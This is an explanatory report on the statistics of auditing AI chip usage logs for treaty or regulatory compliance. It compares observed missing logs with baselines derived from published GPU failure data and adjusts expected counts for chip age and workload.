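# Testing whether missing AI chip usage logs exceed what hardware failure explains

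## Why an auditor counts missing logs

Companies train a large AI model by running thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, for weeks or months. Several researchers have proposed that every chip keep a record of what it did, called here its usage log, so that governments can check whether training follows agreed rules. The operator, meaning the party that runs the chips, would have to account for them. An auditor would read the logs at intervals to see whether any chip took part in forbidden training. The operator might be a company under a domestic regulator or a state that has signed a treaty.

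Some logs will be missing when the auditor comes to read them, because chips break and a broken chip's log may be lost. But an operator with something to hide could also destroy a log and blame a fault, and a single missing log often looks the same in both cases. The auditor can instead count the missing logs. If there are many more than ordinary failure would produce, the excess needs an explanation.

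Suppose an auditor reads the logs from a fleet of 14,400 chips every quarter, and half of one percent of the chips lose their logs for innocent reasons in that time. The auditor expects 72 missing logs but finds 100. The extra 28 could be due to bad luck, a poor batch of hardware, or the operator hiding something.

### How the logs would work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the design that later proposals cite and extend. A model in training consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and each chip holds some of them in memory. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, interrupts the work at random moments and copies those weights into storage that the operator keeps. It also computes a hash of them, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. The same weights always give the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct other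 weights to match it. The chip then either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it, sends it to a server the auditor trusts, and waits for an acknowledgement before resuming work. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in innocuous weights just before each copy.

The hash alone reveals nothing about the model, but the auditor can later ask the operator for the matching weights and a transcript of the training that produced them (the data, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model). Checking that a transcript is genuine is hard, and Shavit leaves much of that problem open. If the check works, one log from a forbidden run is enough to expose the run.

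This is why the auditor can get by with inspecting a fraction of the chips. Suppose a forbidden run occupies a tenth of the example fleet, 1,440 chips, for a whole quarter. At the rate Shavit uses for illustration, one snapshot every ten days, each of those chips makes about nine snapshots, and the chance that a given chip makes none is e<sup>−9</sup>, or about one in 8,000. Practically all 1,440 chips therefore carry evidence. An inspector who picks a chip at random misses them nine times in ten, but 22 picks in a row all miss with probability 0.9<sup>22</sup>, just under 10%. In general, if a share *q* of the fleet carries evidence, the number of chips *s* that the auditor must inspect to catch the run with probability *p* is

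*s* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*).

Shavit's full formula also allows for the chance that a chip made no snapshot, and for runs that last through several rounds of inspection.

### Why logs go missing

The same arithmetic gives a violator a reason to lose logs. Shavit assumes an operator who may gain from breaking the rules but will break them only while still appearing to comply. Such an operator cannot refuse to hand over a chip, because Shavit treats refusal as a sign of guilt, much as a financial auditor would. Tampering with the logging hardware is also risky, because most physical attacks on a chip leave damage that an inspector could find. But a burnt-out or shredded chip has no readable log and may show no trace of tampering, and the operator can give a believable explanation for the loss.

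If the auditor reads the logs from every chip, the violator must lose all the incriminating ones, because a single surviving log is enough to expose the run. If the auditor only samples chips, each lost log improves the violator's odds of avoiding detection. A large run is hard to hide in either case, because 1,440 missing logs would be twenty times the number expected in the example. But the missing logs from a run on 28 chips could pass for a quarter's ordinary hardware failures, and even a small run can matter. Shavit estimates that ten of Nvidia's H100 chips working at perfect efficiency for a year could train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

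Honest operators also lose logs, for example when memory fails, a technician returns a faulty board to the manufacturer before the auditor arrives, or a network fault keeps a message from reaching the server. If hashes are stored only on the chip, a failure on the last day of the quarter can erase the whole quarter's record, whereas hashes that have already reached the auditor's server survive. Shavit suggests on-chip storage for data centres with no outside connection, which is presumably where an auditor would most want a second copy.

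Shavit says in a footnote that in "the rare scenario" where one owner loses "a large number of chips", or has them destroyed beyond recognition, the auditor or an international consortium can investigate whether the owner is lying. The footnote doesn't define "large", and no fixed number would suit every fleet. A hundred lost chips would be alarming in a fleet of 1,000 but fewer than expected in a fleet of 100,000, where the example's baseline predicts 500. The footnote also covers only lost or destroyed chips, but a chip can still be in its rack, with its serial number intact, and have a log that nobody can read. These gaps are understandable in a high-level design that comes with a list of open problems, but they leave the auditor without a rule for when to investigate.

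### What later proposals do about lost chips

Later proposals mostly try to make loss harder to fake. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty under which states would register their AI chips, by serial number where there is one. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until the treaty's oversight body had arranged to certify their destruction, and no party could destroy a chip unsupervised. An operator who reported a dead chip would therefore have to be able to produce it. But having the chip does not recover a log from failed memory, so the auditor would still have missing logs to count.

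*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes a similar approach based on sampling, in which auditors would check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture to destruction. One option it considers for stopping an operator from secretly deleting records is to have each chip keep a secure running count of the records it has produced, so that a deleted record leaves a gap in the sequence. This works well as long as the chip can still report its count, but if the chip fails, the count is lost along with the records.

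Another of their options, which would help more with missing logs, is to require the chip to send out its records periodically and to disable some of its functions if no confirmation comes back. Records would then leave the chip before it had much chance to fail, and a failure would lose the auditor only the records made since the last confirmed message.

Alternatively, an auditor can ask how much computing the missing logs could hide, whatever the cause. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips in a data centre and operators who keep a registry of what those chips did. The operator then argues that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. In the example, 100 chips with no log for a 91-day quarter leave up to 218,400 chip-hours unexplained, about 0.7% of the fleet's total. The auditor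 may not need to know why the logs are missing if the rules concern only runs far larger than that, but the cause matters if the threshold is lower or if gaps can add up over several quarters.

The more recent *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that authorities have already located and are monitoring the vast majority of AI chips. It adds a requirement to log training data for review, which would create more records that could go missing.

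None of these proposals appears to specify a statistical test for missing logs, or a number at which losses become suspicious. Baker and colleagues come closest, noting that verification methods based on sampling and approximation may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise. They recommend a graded response to ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification, but an auditor would still have to decide when a count of missing logs is ambiguous.

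### Three kinds of audit

The right test depends on how the auditor chose the chips, and there are three cases to keep apart.

In a census, the auditor tries to read every log in the fleet. The number missing, 100 out of 14,400, is therefore known exactly, and the only randomness is in which chips failed. The test compares that count with the 72 expected from the baseline.

In a random sample of 600 chips, for example, the baseline predicts three missing logs. If 100 logs are missing across the whole fleet, the sample will contain about four of them on average, but hardware failure alone would produce five or more in a sample of that size nearly one time in five. So a sample that is excellent for catching a large run through a surviving log can be nearly useless for judging whether a modest number of losses is too many. The auditor must also record unreadable chips as findings, because replacing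 them with other chips would let a violator avoid detection in the way the sampling was meant to prevent.

The last case is an inspection with notice, in which the auditor gives the operator a list of serial numbers and the operator produces those chips some days later. Shavit's scheme can work this way, since it allows operators to ship the selected chips to a neutral site. Even if the auditor chose the chips at random, the operator knows which logs will be checked once it has seen the list. If listed chips fail after that, the auditor should compare their failure rate with that of the unlisted chips over the same few days, rather than with the quarterly baseline for the whole fleet.

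### The vocabulary of testing, in a small example

Suppose an auditor tries to read every chip at a site with only 400 chips and finds five logs missing. At the same baseline of half a percent per quarter, the expected number is two.

A statistical test starts from an assumption that the evidence might contradict, called the null hypothesis. Here it is that every loss was benign, that each chip had a 0.5% chance of losing its log, and that one chip's failure had no bearing on another's. Under that assumption the probability of exactly *k* missing logs follows the binomial formula, the one that governs repeated tosses of a weighted coin:

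P(*k*) = C(400, *k*) × 0.005<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.995<sup>400−*k*</sup>,

where C(400, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chips out of 400.

| Missing logs | Probability of exactly this many | Probability of this many or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 59.5% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 32.3% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 14.2% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| 6 or more | 1.6% | 1.6% |

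The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one the auditor found. For five missing logs it is 5.2%, so an honest site would be missing five or more logs in about one quarter out of nineteen. This is not the probability that the operator is innocent, though it is often misread that way, because the calculation assumes innocence and uses no information about how common cheating is.

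To turn the p-value into a decision, the auditor needs to set a threshold before seeing the count. Suppose the rule is to flag a site when the p-value is below 5%. Five missing logs give a p-value just above 5%, so the rule flags the site only if six or more are missing. The false alarm rate, which is the share of honest sites the rule flags, is 1.6% here. It is well under the nominal 5% because logs come in whole numbers and no count gives a p-value of exactly 5%. An auditor who tests twenty honest sites of this size every quarter should still expect to flag one or two of them a year.

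Power is the probability that the test flags concealment of a given size. If an operator destroys four logs in a quarter and the other 396 chips fail at the usual rate, the total reaches the threshold of six only if at least two of those 396 also fail. This happens 59% of the time, so the auditor misses the operator in about two quarters out of five. The test always flags an operator who destroys six logs. It flags one who destroys a single log about 5% of the time, roughly three times the rate for an honest site.

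The auditor can raise the power by lowering the threshold to five, but this also raises the false alarm rate from 1.6% to 5.2%. Choosing a threshold requires a judgement about how much harm each kind of error does, which can't be calculated from these rates. A violator can pass off destroyed logs as malfunctions quarter after quarter if the threshold is too high, while a threshold that is too low forces honest operators to spend their time answering accusations, and they may abandon the agreement.

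### A test without data

Nobody has yet put such a system into regular use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes certificates that chips "could be designed" to generate, recording details such as the size of a workload or the hours a chip has been active. Baker and colleagues point to a limited, open-source version of signed certificates for AI workloads, but warn that many of the technologies they discuss have yet to be built or seriously tested. Scher and Thiergart thought most of the mechanisms in their survey needed years of research before they could be used. In March 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, published a plain-language version of that survey. MIRI's *Summary* still presents logging chip activity for later audit as one option among several.

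No real series of missing chip logs therefore exists, so nobody can check a proposed test against a fleet known to be honest or one known to have cheated. The figure of half a percent in the example is an assumption. A working auditor would have to estimate it from records of chip failures in ordinary data centres. Operators keep these records for their own purposes, and the records count failed hardware and interrupted jobs rather than lost logs.

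## Defining a missing log and setting the baseline rate

An auditor who compares 100 missing logs with an expected 72 needs to count the same kind of event in both numbers. The count of 100 depends on what the auditor defines as missing. The auditor estimates the expected 72 from records of broken hardware, using a short formula and, at present, some guesswork.

### Counting the gaps

The auditor begins with a register that lists, by serial number, every chip that should have a log. A list of rack slots would not be enough, because a replacement chip goes into the same slot as the dead one, and the replacement's log starts on the day it arrived. Both chips belong on the register, and the dead one stays there until the auditor has either read its log or recorded the log as missing. The auditor should hold the register, because an operator who could delete a chip's entry could keep the auditor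 from looking for its log.

For each chip, the auditor then notes the date of the last successful reading. A later failure cannot erase what the auditor copied on that date, so only the records made since then are at risk. The time since that reading is the chip's exposure. In the example, 14,400 chips with an exposure of a quarter of a year each have a total of 3,600 chip-years.

In real fleets, chips have different exposure times. If the operator installed 3,000 of the 14,400 chips one month before the reading, the total is only 3,100 chip-years (11,400 × 1/4 plus 3,000 × 1/12), and the expected count falls in proportion, from 72 to 62. An auditor who credited every chip with a full quarter would allow the operator ten more losses than the fleet's exposure justifies. An auditor could also credit a chip with too little time. A chip that was out of reach at the last reading has been exposed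 for two quarters, so it is twice as likely to have lost its log.

The auditor now tries to read every log on the register and sorts the gaps into four classes.

| What the auditor finds | What the auditor does | How the gap counts |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is present but dead | Checks the serial number and tries to read the log memory directly | Missing if that fails |
| The chip is away for repair | Gets confirmation from the repairer and sets a deadline | Pending, then missing if the deadline passes |
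| The chip works but its log is unreadable | Copies the storage and checks the firmware | Missing, with no hardware failure to explain it |
| The chip is gone | Asks for shipping or destruction records | Missing, and also listed separately |

A chip can fail without its log going missing, because the computing circuits can fail while the memory that holds the log survives. A laboratory may be able to read that memory.

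Chips under repair need a separate class because there may be many of them. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes two years of running Vela, a cluster in IBM's cloud. On average, about 2% of its hosts (the servers that hold the chips) crashed each month, and at worst 5% did. The main cause was failure of the board that carries the chips, which meant IBM had to remove the system and, in most cases, have the vendor fix or replace it. If 2% of the example's chips left for repair every month and each was away for a month, 288 would be absent on any reading day, four times the expected number of missing logs. Most of those logs would come back with the chips. An auditor who counted them all as missing would accuse an honest operator, but ignoring them would let a dishonest operator hide incriminating chips by listing them as under repair. A deadline for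 returning the logs deals with both problems, provided the repairer has instructions not to wipe them.

Hardware failure doesn't remove a chip from the building, so a baseline built from failure rates includes no allowance for chips that are physically missing. If the rules forbid unsupervised destruction, as the draft treaty on superintelligence would, the expected number of missing chips is close to zero, and even a few need individual explanations.

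The auditor also has to distinguish a missing log from an empty one. At Shavit's illustrative rate of an average of one snapshot every ten days, a chip has a 14% chance (e<sup>−2</sup>) of taking no snapshots in a given 20 days. If the operator is honest, about two chips in a fleet of 14,400 should have readable logs that contain nothing for the whole quarter. With the secure running count that Baker and colleagues propose, the auditor could tell whether a gap occurred by chance or because someone deleted a record. Without such a count, the auditor cannot safely treat short gaps as lost records.

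All of these rules, including the repair deadline, must be written down before the reading. Otherwise both sides will argue over each awkward case already knowing whether it raises or lowers the total.

### The baseline formula

Suppose chips fail at a rate of *λ* per year and the exposure is *t* years. The chance that a given chip fails during that time is 1 − e<sup>−*λt*</sup>, which is very close to *λt* when failures are rare. Only some failures destroy the log, and *d* stands for that share. Logs can also disappear from chips that keep working, through corrupted storage or a software fault, and *w* is the chance of this over the same period. The baseline rate is then

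*b* = *λ* × *d* × *t* + *w*,

and the expected count is *b* times the number of chips. If exposures differ, the auditor multiplies *λd* by the total exposure instead and adds *w* for each chip.

The example's failure rate comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 language models. Meta trained the largest model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip). Faulty GPUs interrupted training 148 times in 54 days, which is 2,424 GPU-years across all 16,384 chips. That is a failure rate of 6.1% a year if each interruption was a different chip failing permanently.

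The share of failures that destroy the log is set at one third. This is an assumption made for illustration, with no measurement behind it. The example also assumes that working chips never lose their logs, so *w* is zero. For one quarter,

*b* = 0.061 × 1/3 × 1/4 + 0 ≈ 0.5%,

and 0.5% of 14,400 chips is 72. (Without the rounding it would be 73.)

The auditor can also use the formula to estimate how many failed chips should still have readable logs. A failure rate of 6.1% a year means about 220 failed chips per quarter, and if a third of them lose their logs, about 147 should still have readable ones. An operator who blames 100 missing logs on hardware failure should be able to produce roughly 147 dead chips with readable logs. If it can produce only 20, then either failures destroy logs far more often than one time in three, or some of the claimed failures were not hardware failures.

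Reading the logs more often reduces the exposure because fewer logs are missing at each reading and each missing log covers a shorter period. The number of missing logs per year stays the same, since the chips still fail at the same rate.

| Time between readings | Expected missing logs per reading | Expected per quarter | Chip-days of history lost per quarter, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 72 | 72 | 6,552 |
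| One month | 24 | 72 | 2,184 |
| One week | 5.5 | 72 | 504 |
| One day | 0.8 | 72 | 72 |

Daily readings make a long forbidden run much harder to hide. If logs are read quarterly, an operator can use 28 chips for 90 days and destroy their logs on the last day. If logs are read daily, the operator would have to lose 28 logs every day, when only 0.8 losses a day are expected, or report the chips dead at the start and hand them over.

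Sending copies to the auditor's server has the same effect as very frequent reading, but it makes *w* more important. If one daily message in a thousand failed to arrive, about 14 logs would be missing each day, far more than the 0.8 from hardware failure. The acknowledgement in Shavit's design would turn most of those losses into delays, provided the chip keeps each record until the acknowledgement arrives and resends it if necessary.

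### What the field data count

The 148 events behind the 6.1% are interruptions, or times when the training job stopped. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in the 54 days, 47 of them planned. It traced about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. It attributed 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs, 72 to faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory (the large, fast memory beside the processor), and 48 to faults in other parts of the GPU.

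Adding the memory faults to the baseline raises the rate to 9.1% a year and the example's expected count to 109, more than the 100 logs the auditor found missing. Adding every GPU fault raises these to 11.1% and 133. So the example contains an excess only if the auditor is right to leave the memory faults out, and that depends on where the firmware keeps the log.

People use "failure rate" to mean the rate of interruptions, errors, repairs or permanent failures, which are different quantities. An error is a fault that the chip or its driver reports. A repair happens when staff decide to take hardware out of service, and a permanent failure means the chip will never work again. One bad chip may report hundreds of errors and interrupt several jobs before anyone removes it, and the repair may also remove seven healthy chips that share its board.

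Critical errors can far outnumber permanent failures. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Over 895 days, its A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100, logged 14,821 critical errors, but staff replaced only four of them, all because they would not start. Over 9.6 million GPU-hours, that is about 13 errors per GPU per year and a replacement rate of 0.4% a year. The H100s had 1,821 errors and two replacements over 146 days and 2.1 million GPU-hours, a replacement rate of 0.8% a year. An auditor who counted each critical error as a dead chip would set the A100 baseline more than 3,000 times too high.

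Errors do matter if the log is kept in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. The most common serious hardware fault on Delta's A100s was in a helper processor on the GPU. Cui and colleagues counted 3,857 of these faults, or about 3.5 per GPU per year, and each required a reset or staff intervention. Resets at that rate would repeatedly erase a log in volatile memory, so a usable design needs storage that keeps its contents through a reboot.

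Many interruptions don't even need a reset. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), a paper on a system for fast recovery from failures, cites a report on 19 large training jobs at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. A separate study of 256 GPUs put the share at 73%. In one common case, the GPU isolates an uncorrectable memory error and the driver ends the affected program, but the chip stays usable and its log would probably survive.

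Fault names can also mislead. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 17 failure events in 55 days on a Korean cluster of 504 B200 GPUs, a newer Nvidia model. Two were GPUs that had "fallen off the bus", which means that the host could no longer detect the chip. Nvidia recommends rebooting, although the name sounds final. Operators also excluded some servers from jobs, often because they were slow, and three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions. Lablup warns that exclusions do not correspond one-to-one with hardware defects.

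Among the larger fleets, Meta's provides the best evidence that failure rates change over time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) breaks down 678 unexpected interruptions of a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Memory faults caused the most, at 155, while faulty GPU computing, once the top cause, had fallen to 50. The reported overall rate is 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds eight GPUs, the 678 interruptions occurred over about 6,460 GPU-years, and the rate for faulty computing is 0.8% per GPU per year, an eighth of the Llama 3 figure.

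Salpekar and colleagues credit the improvement to fixes for specific faults and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". The isolation could mislead an auditor, because an isolated GPU can no longer interrupt the job but may still be broken, and its log may still be lost. A few machines can also cause many interruptions. In the paper's list, 37 interruptions from numerical errors came from only seven servers.

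Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a much smaller cluster from 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 GPUs, a model launched in 2017, and recorded all 58 hardware incidents over a year. Resets fixed 50 of them. The other eight were real hardware failures, from which they calculate an annual device failure rate of 6.25%. Its closeness to the 6.1% from Llama 3 is a coincidence, because five of the eight failures were in ordinary processors, two were in network cards and only one was in a GPU. The GPU failure rate was therefore 0.8%. The team had also stress-tested the chips before use and rejected the weak ones.

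Some reported rates are much higher. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports one to two GPU failures a week on the 384 GPUs that trained BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, or 14% to 27% a year. IBM's 2% a month is 24% a year, but it counts crashed hosts with eight GPUs each, and any number of the eight may have failed, including none.

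The failure rate and the share of failures that destroy the log have to describe the same events, so routinely multiplying a rate from this list by one third would be a mistake. The share may be close to zero for interruptions that a restart can fix, and it could be close to one for chips that will never start again. If every replaced chip loses its log, Delta's A100 replacement rate gives an expected count of 13 for the example fleet and the H100 rate gives 30, both far below the example's baseline of 72. That baseline is therefore generous to the operator, unless logs are much more fragile than the chips that carry them.

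### Logs lost on working chips

There is even less data on the second part of the formula. The closest parallel to a usage log is probably the InfoROM, a small memory on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs that keeps configuration data and error counts when the power is off. Nvidia's driver can detect and warn of corruption in the InfoROM, so operators could count such cases. But Meta's two lists of interruptions and Lablup's list have no category for them, because the lists cover events that disrupted training, and a GPU with a damaged InfoROM can often keep working.

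Monitoring data can go missing while a GPU is still in service. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, tried to predict GPU failures at ByteDance from temperature, power and error readings taken every minute, and found that some optional counters "may disappear for days". They filled the gaps by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side, which is reasonable for temperature but can't show an auditor what a chip was computing. They give no rate for such gaps, and a log designed as evidence should be more reliable than an optional counter. Still, software faults made up 46% of the maintenance tickets in their data and hardware faults 41%, so an auditor should not assume that logs vanish only when chips break.

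Even a small *w* matters. If one working chip in a thousand lost its log each quarter, the expected count would rise from 72 to 86, and half of the apparent excess in the example would disappear. The auditor could measure *w* by running a trial on chips whose operator has no reason to hide anything. To show with 95% confidence that *w* is below one in 10,000 per quarter, the auditor would need about 30,000 chip-quarters with no lost logs, which is two quarters of data from a fleet the size of the example.

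### How uncertain the baseline is

Even a careful count of failures gives only an estimate of the underlying rate. Cao and colleagues' result is an extreme case, because they saw only one GPU failure in 128 GPU-years. If the true rate were 4.4% a year, they would have expected 5.6 failures and had a 2.5% chance of seeing one or none. If it were 0.02% a year, they would have expected 0.025 failures and had a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one. The result is compatible with every rate between those limits, and the upper limit is more than 200 times the lower.

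The same calculation for the other fleets gives the ranges below, which statisticians call 95% confidence intervals.

| Fleet | Event counted | Events | GPU-years | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, H100s | Interruptions from faulty GPUs | 148 | 2,424 | 6.1% | 5.2% to 7.2% |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | Interruptions from faulty GPU computing | 50 | 6,460 | 0.8% | 0.6% to 1.0% |
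| Delta, A100s | GPUs replaced | 4 | 1,099 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 0.9% |
| Delta, H100s | GPUs replaced | 2 | 243 | 0.8% | 0.1% to 3.0% |
| Lablup, B200s | GPUs the host could not detect | 2 | 76 | 2.6% | 0.3% to 9.5% |
| Second-hand V100s | GPU failures | 1 | 128 | 0.8% | 0.02% to 4.4% |

The intervals assume that failures are independent, and they should be wider when chips fail in groups. They also cover only random variation within each fleet. The ranges for Meta's two training jobs are narrow and far apart, so chance cannot explain the difference. The hardware, the maintenance or the way staff classified faults changed between the two jobs. An auditor who applied the 2024 rate to a fleet that behaved like the later one would expect 72 missing logs when nine would be normal, and could overlook more than 60 that the operator had destroyed.

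The share of failures that destroy the log is also uncertain. Suppose the auditor, instead of assuming one third, examined 30 failed chips and found that ten had unreadable logs. The relative standard error of that estimate is about 26%, compared with 8% for a failure rate based on 148 events. Because the two errors are independent, the combined relative error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 27%. The 95% range for the expected count runs from about 42 to 122. A finding of 100 missing logs is inside that range, so the auditor could not tell whether there was an excess.

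Examining more dead chips is an easy way to reduce the error. With 220 dead chips, about the number the example fleet would produce in a quarter, the combined error falls to 13% and the range narrows to 56 to 92. The auditor should take these chips from a fleet that is not under suspicion, because an operator that destroys logs will raise the share of dead chips whose logs are unreadable.

### Who should supply the baseline

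Operators have the best records of their own failures, but they also have a strong interest in a high baseline. In the example, each extra tenth of a percentage point in the quarterly rate adds 14 to the expected count, which lets the operator destroy 14 more logs without increasing the apparent excess. The operator could inflate the rate by recording temporary faults as failures or by retiring chips that still work. It could also destroy logs from the first quarter onward. If it destroyed 28 every quarter, its losses would average 100, and a later count of 100 would look normal. An operator's past losses are therefore a poor baseline for that operator unless they date from before it had anything to hide.

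The manufacturer is an alternative source, since it receives faulty hardware from many customers. It probably has the opposite bias because it wants its chips to look reliable, although it may also be reluctant to embarrass a large customer. Nvidia already publishes its spending on warranty claims. According to Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026), it paid $81 million in 2024 and $894 million in 2025, and its claims rose from 0.17% to 0.90% of product sales during 2025.

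These figures are in dollars and cover gaming cards as well as AI chips. A claims rate of 0.90% would mean that 0.90% of chips had failed only if the average claim cost as much as the average product and the claims were for products sold that quarter. Warranty Week attributes part of the rise to growing sales and part to costlier repairs, as tariffs and a memory shortage pushed up prices, so the claims rate could have risen even if chips failed no more often. An auditor needs the number of units returned, by model and date of sale, which Nvidia could supply in confidence.

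Pooling failure records from many operators would reduce the influence of any one of them. The auditor could also exclude each operator's records from the baseline for its own fleet, so that exaggerating its failures would help only its competitors. Companies do share this kind of data when they benefit from it. In the Korean cluster that Lablup describes, five organisations, including Nvidia's Korean subsidiary, shared a monitoring system and together diagnosed a storage fault that none of them could have isolated alone. But they were partners who all wanted to keep one training job running. Rivals under investigation would need a stronger reason to share, such as a rule making shared failure records a condition of operating the chips.

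The auditor could also run a trial fleet with the same chips and logging firmware. This is the only option that measures lost logs directly, without a separate estimate of how many failures destroy them, but it is expensive. If a trial as large as the example fleet lost 72 logs in a quarter, the true expected number could still be anywhere between 56 and 91.

Whichever source the auditor chooses, the parties should agree on the baseline before the reading and apply any revision only to later quarters. If credible sources disagree, the auditor can run the test with each of their figures. If there is still an excess with the highest figure, the auditor doesn't need to decide which source is right. In the example, 100 missing logs exceed the expected 72 but not the 109 expected if memory faults count, so the auditor would have to settle whether to count them before accusing anyone. A baseline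 from other fleets fits this one only if the chips are of similar age and do similar work.

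## Adjusting the expected count for age, position and workload

The expected count of 72 is calculated as if all 14,400 chips were equally likely to lose their logs. A chip's risk depends on how long it has been running, how hot it gets and possibly how heavily it is used. An auditor who has this information for each chip can calculate an expected count for this fleet, and the correction can be large enough to create or remove an excess of missing logs.

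### How the failure rate changes with age

Engineers describe ageing with the hazard, which is the rate at which chips still working at a given age fail. If *F*(*t*) is the share of chips that have failed by age *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the rate at which that share is growing, the hazard is

*h*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) / (1 − *F*(*t*)).

Dividing by the share of chips still working leaves out chips that have already failed. Suppose half of a batch survives to its fourth year, and a tenth of the original batch fails during that year. Then a survivor's chance of failing that year is 20%, not 10%.

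Textbooks often draw the hazard as a bathtub-shaped curve. It starts high because some chips leave the factory with defects and fail early, then drops and stays flat for a long time, and finally climbs as parts wear out. Manufacturers and operators try to remove the early failures through burn-in, running new hardware under heavy load so that weak units fail before they enter service.

The Weibull model is a common formula for a hazard that rises or falls with age:

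*h*(*t*) = (*k*/*η*) × (*t*/*η*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>.

The scale *η* is the age by which 63% of chips have failed. The hazard falls with age if the shape *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. A single Weibull curve can't produce a bathtub-shaped hazard, which falls, levels off and then rises, so analysts combine several.

The auditor needs the chance that a chip fails between two readings. For a chip that was working at age *a* at the last reading and has now reached age *b*, this is

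1 − exp[(*a*/*η*)<sup>*k*</sup> − (*b*/*η*)<sup>*k*</sup>].

With a shape of 0.6, for example, a chip is about three times as likely to fail in its first quarter as in its fifth. Two weeks of burn-in at normal load would remove about 25% of those first-quarter failures, because the chip would enter service after its two riskiest weeks. The auditor should therefore count a chip's age from when it first ran, which may be earlier than the date it joined the register.

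### Adding up the risks

The rest of the calculation is addition. The auditor applies the baseline formula to each chip separately, with that chip's own chance of failure in place of the fleet's. The result is the chip's loss probability, *p<sub>i</sub>*. The expected count *E* is the sum over all chips, and the auditor compares it with the observed count *O*:

*E* = *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>14,400</sub>, and the ratio is *O*/*E*.

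A ratio of 1 means the fleet lost as many logs as expected from the age, position and workload of its chips. Epidemiologists use the same ratio to compare deaths in a town with the number expected from the ages of its residents.

With the flat baseline, the example's ratio is 100/72, or 1.39. Now suppose 3,600 of the 14,400 chips are new and fail at three times the rate of the 10,800 mature ones. After allowing for logs that survive, the auditor expects to lose 0.5% of the mature chips' logs per quarter and 1.5% of the new chips' logs. That is 54 logs from each group, or 108 in total, so the ratio falls to 0.93 and the 100 missing logs are not an excess.

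This adjustment only works if the 0.5% baseline describes mature chips. A baseline from another fleet is an average over that fleet's mix of ages. If that mix already includes new chips, an auditor who adds an allowance for them counts the same failures twice. In the table, the threefold difference and the 100 missing logs stay the same, and only the fleet that supplied the 0.5% changes.

| Chips in the fleet that supplied the 0.5% | Implied mature rate | Expected count | Observed/expected |
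|---|---|---|---|
| All mature | 0.50% | 108 | 0.93 |
| A quarter new | 0.33% | 72 | 1.39 |
| All new | 0.17% | 36 | 2.78 |

The failure rate in the example comes from Meta's H100s in 2024, when that model had been on sale for about two years. Those chips were probably closer to new than to mature, so if new chips fail more often, the true expected count could be well below 108. An auditor who asks for another operator's failure rate should also ask how old the chips were when it was measured.

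### What happened on Titan

The threefold difference is an assumption, and there is little public data on how AI chips fail with age. The best record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyses how long those GPUs lasted. The team also released the data and code, which other statisticians have reused.

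*GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) reports that Titan's operators had expected a failure every day but saw only one a week in its early years. Failures began to climb in the second half of 2015, and at the peak Titan was losing an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. The cause was a manufacturing fault on the card that carries the GPU rather than in the GPU itself, and heat made it worse.

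One failure a week is an annual rate of 0.3% per GPU, and 12 a day is 23%. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure counts failed jobs and the later one counts nodes taken out of service. If the example fleet had gone through the same change, and a third of failures destroyed the log, its expected count would have risen from about three missing logs a quarter to about 280, and an auditor still using the early baseline would have accused an honest operator.

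*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers the 19,319 GPUs installed in Titan before 2016. Of these, 1,127 fell off the bus, losing contact with the host computer. Another 3,093 had a double-bit failure, in which two bits flip in the same word of memory and the error-correcting code can detect the damage but not repair it. Both were typical signs of failing resistors on the card and often led to a replacement. The remaining 15,099 GPUs had not failed when they left service or when the records ended. Off-the-bus failures were most common when GPUs were about 3.5 years old. Double-bit failures peaked at about the same age, with a second group much later, which may mean they had two causes.

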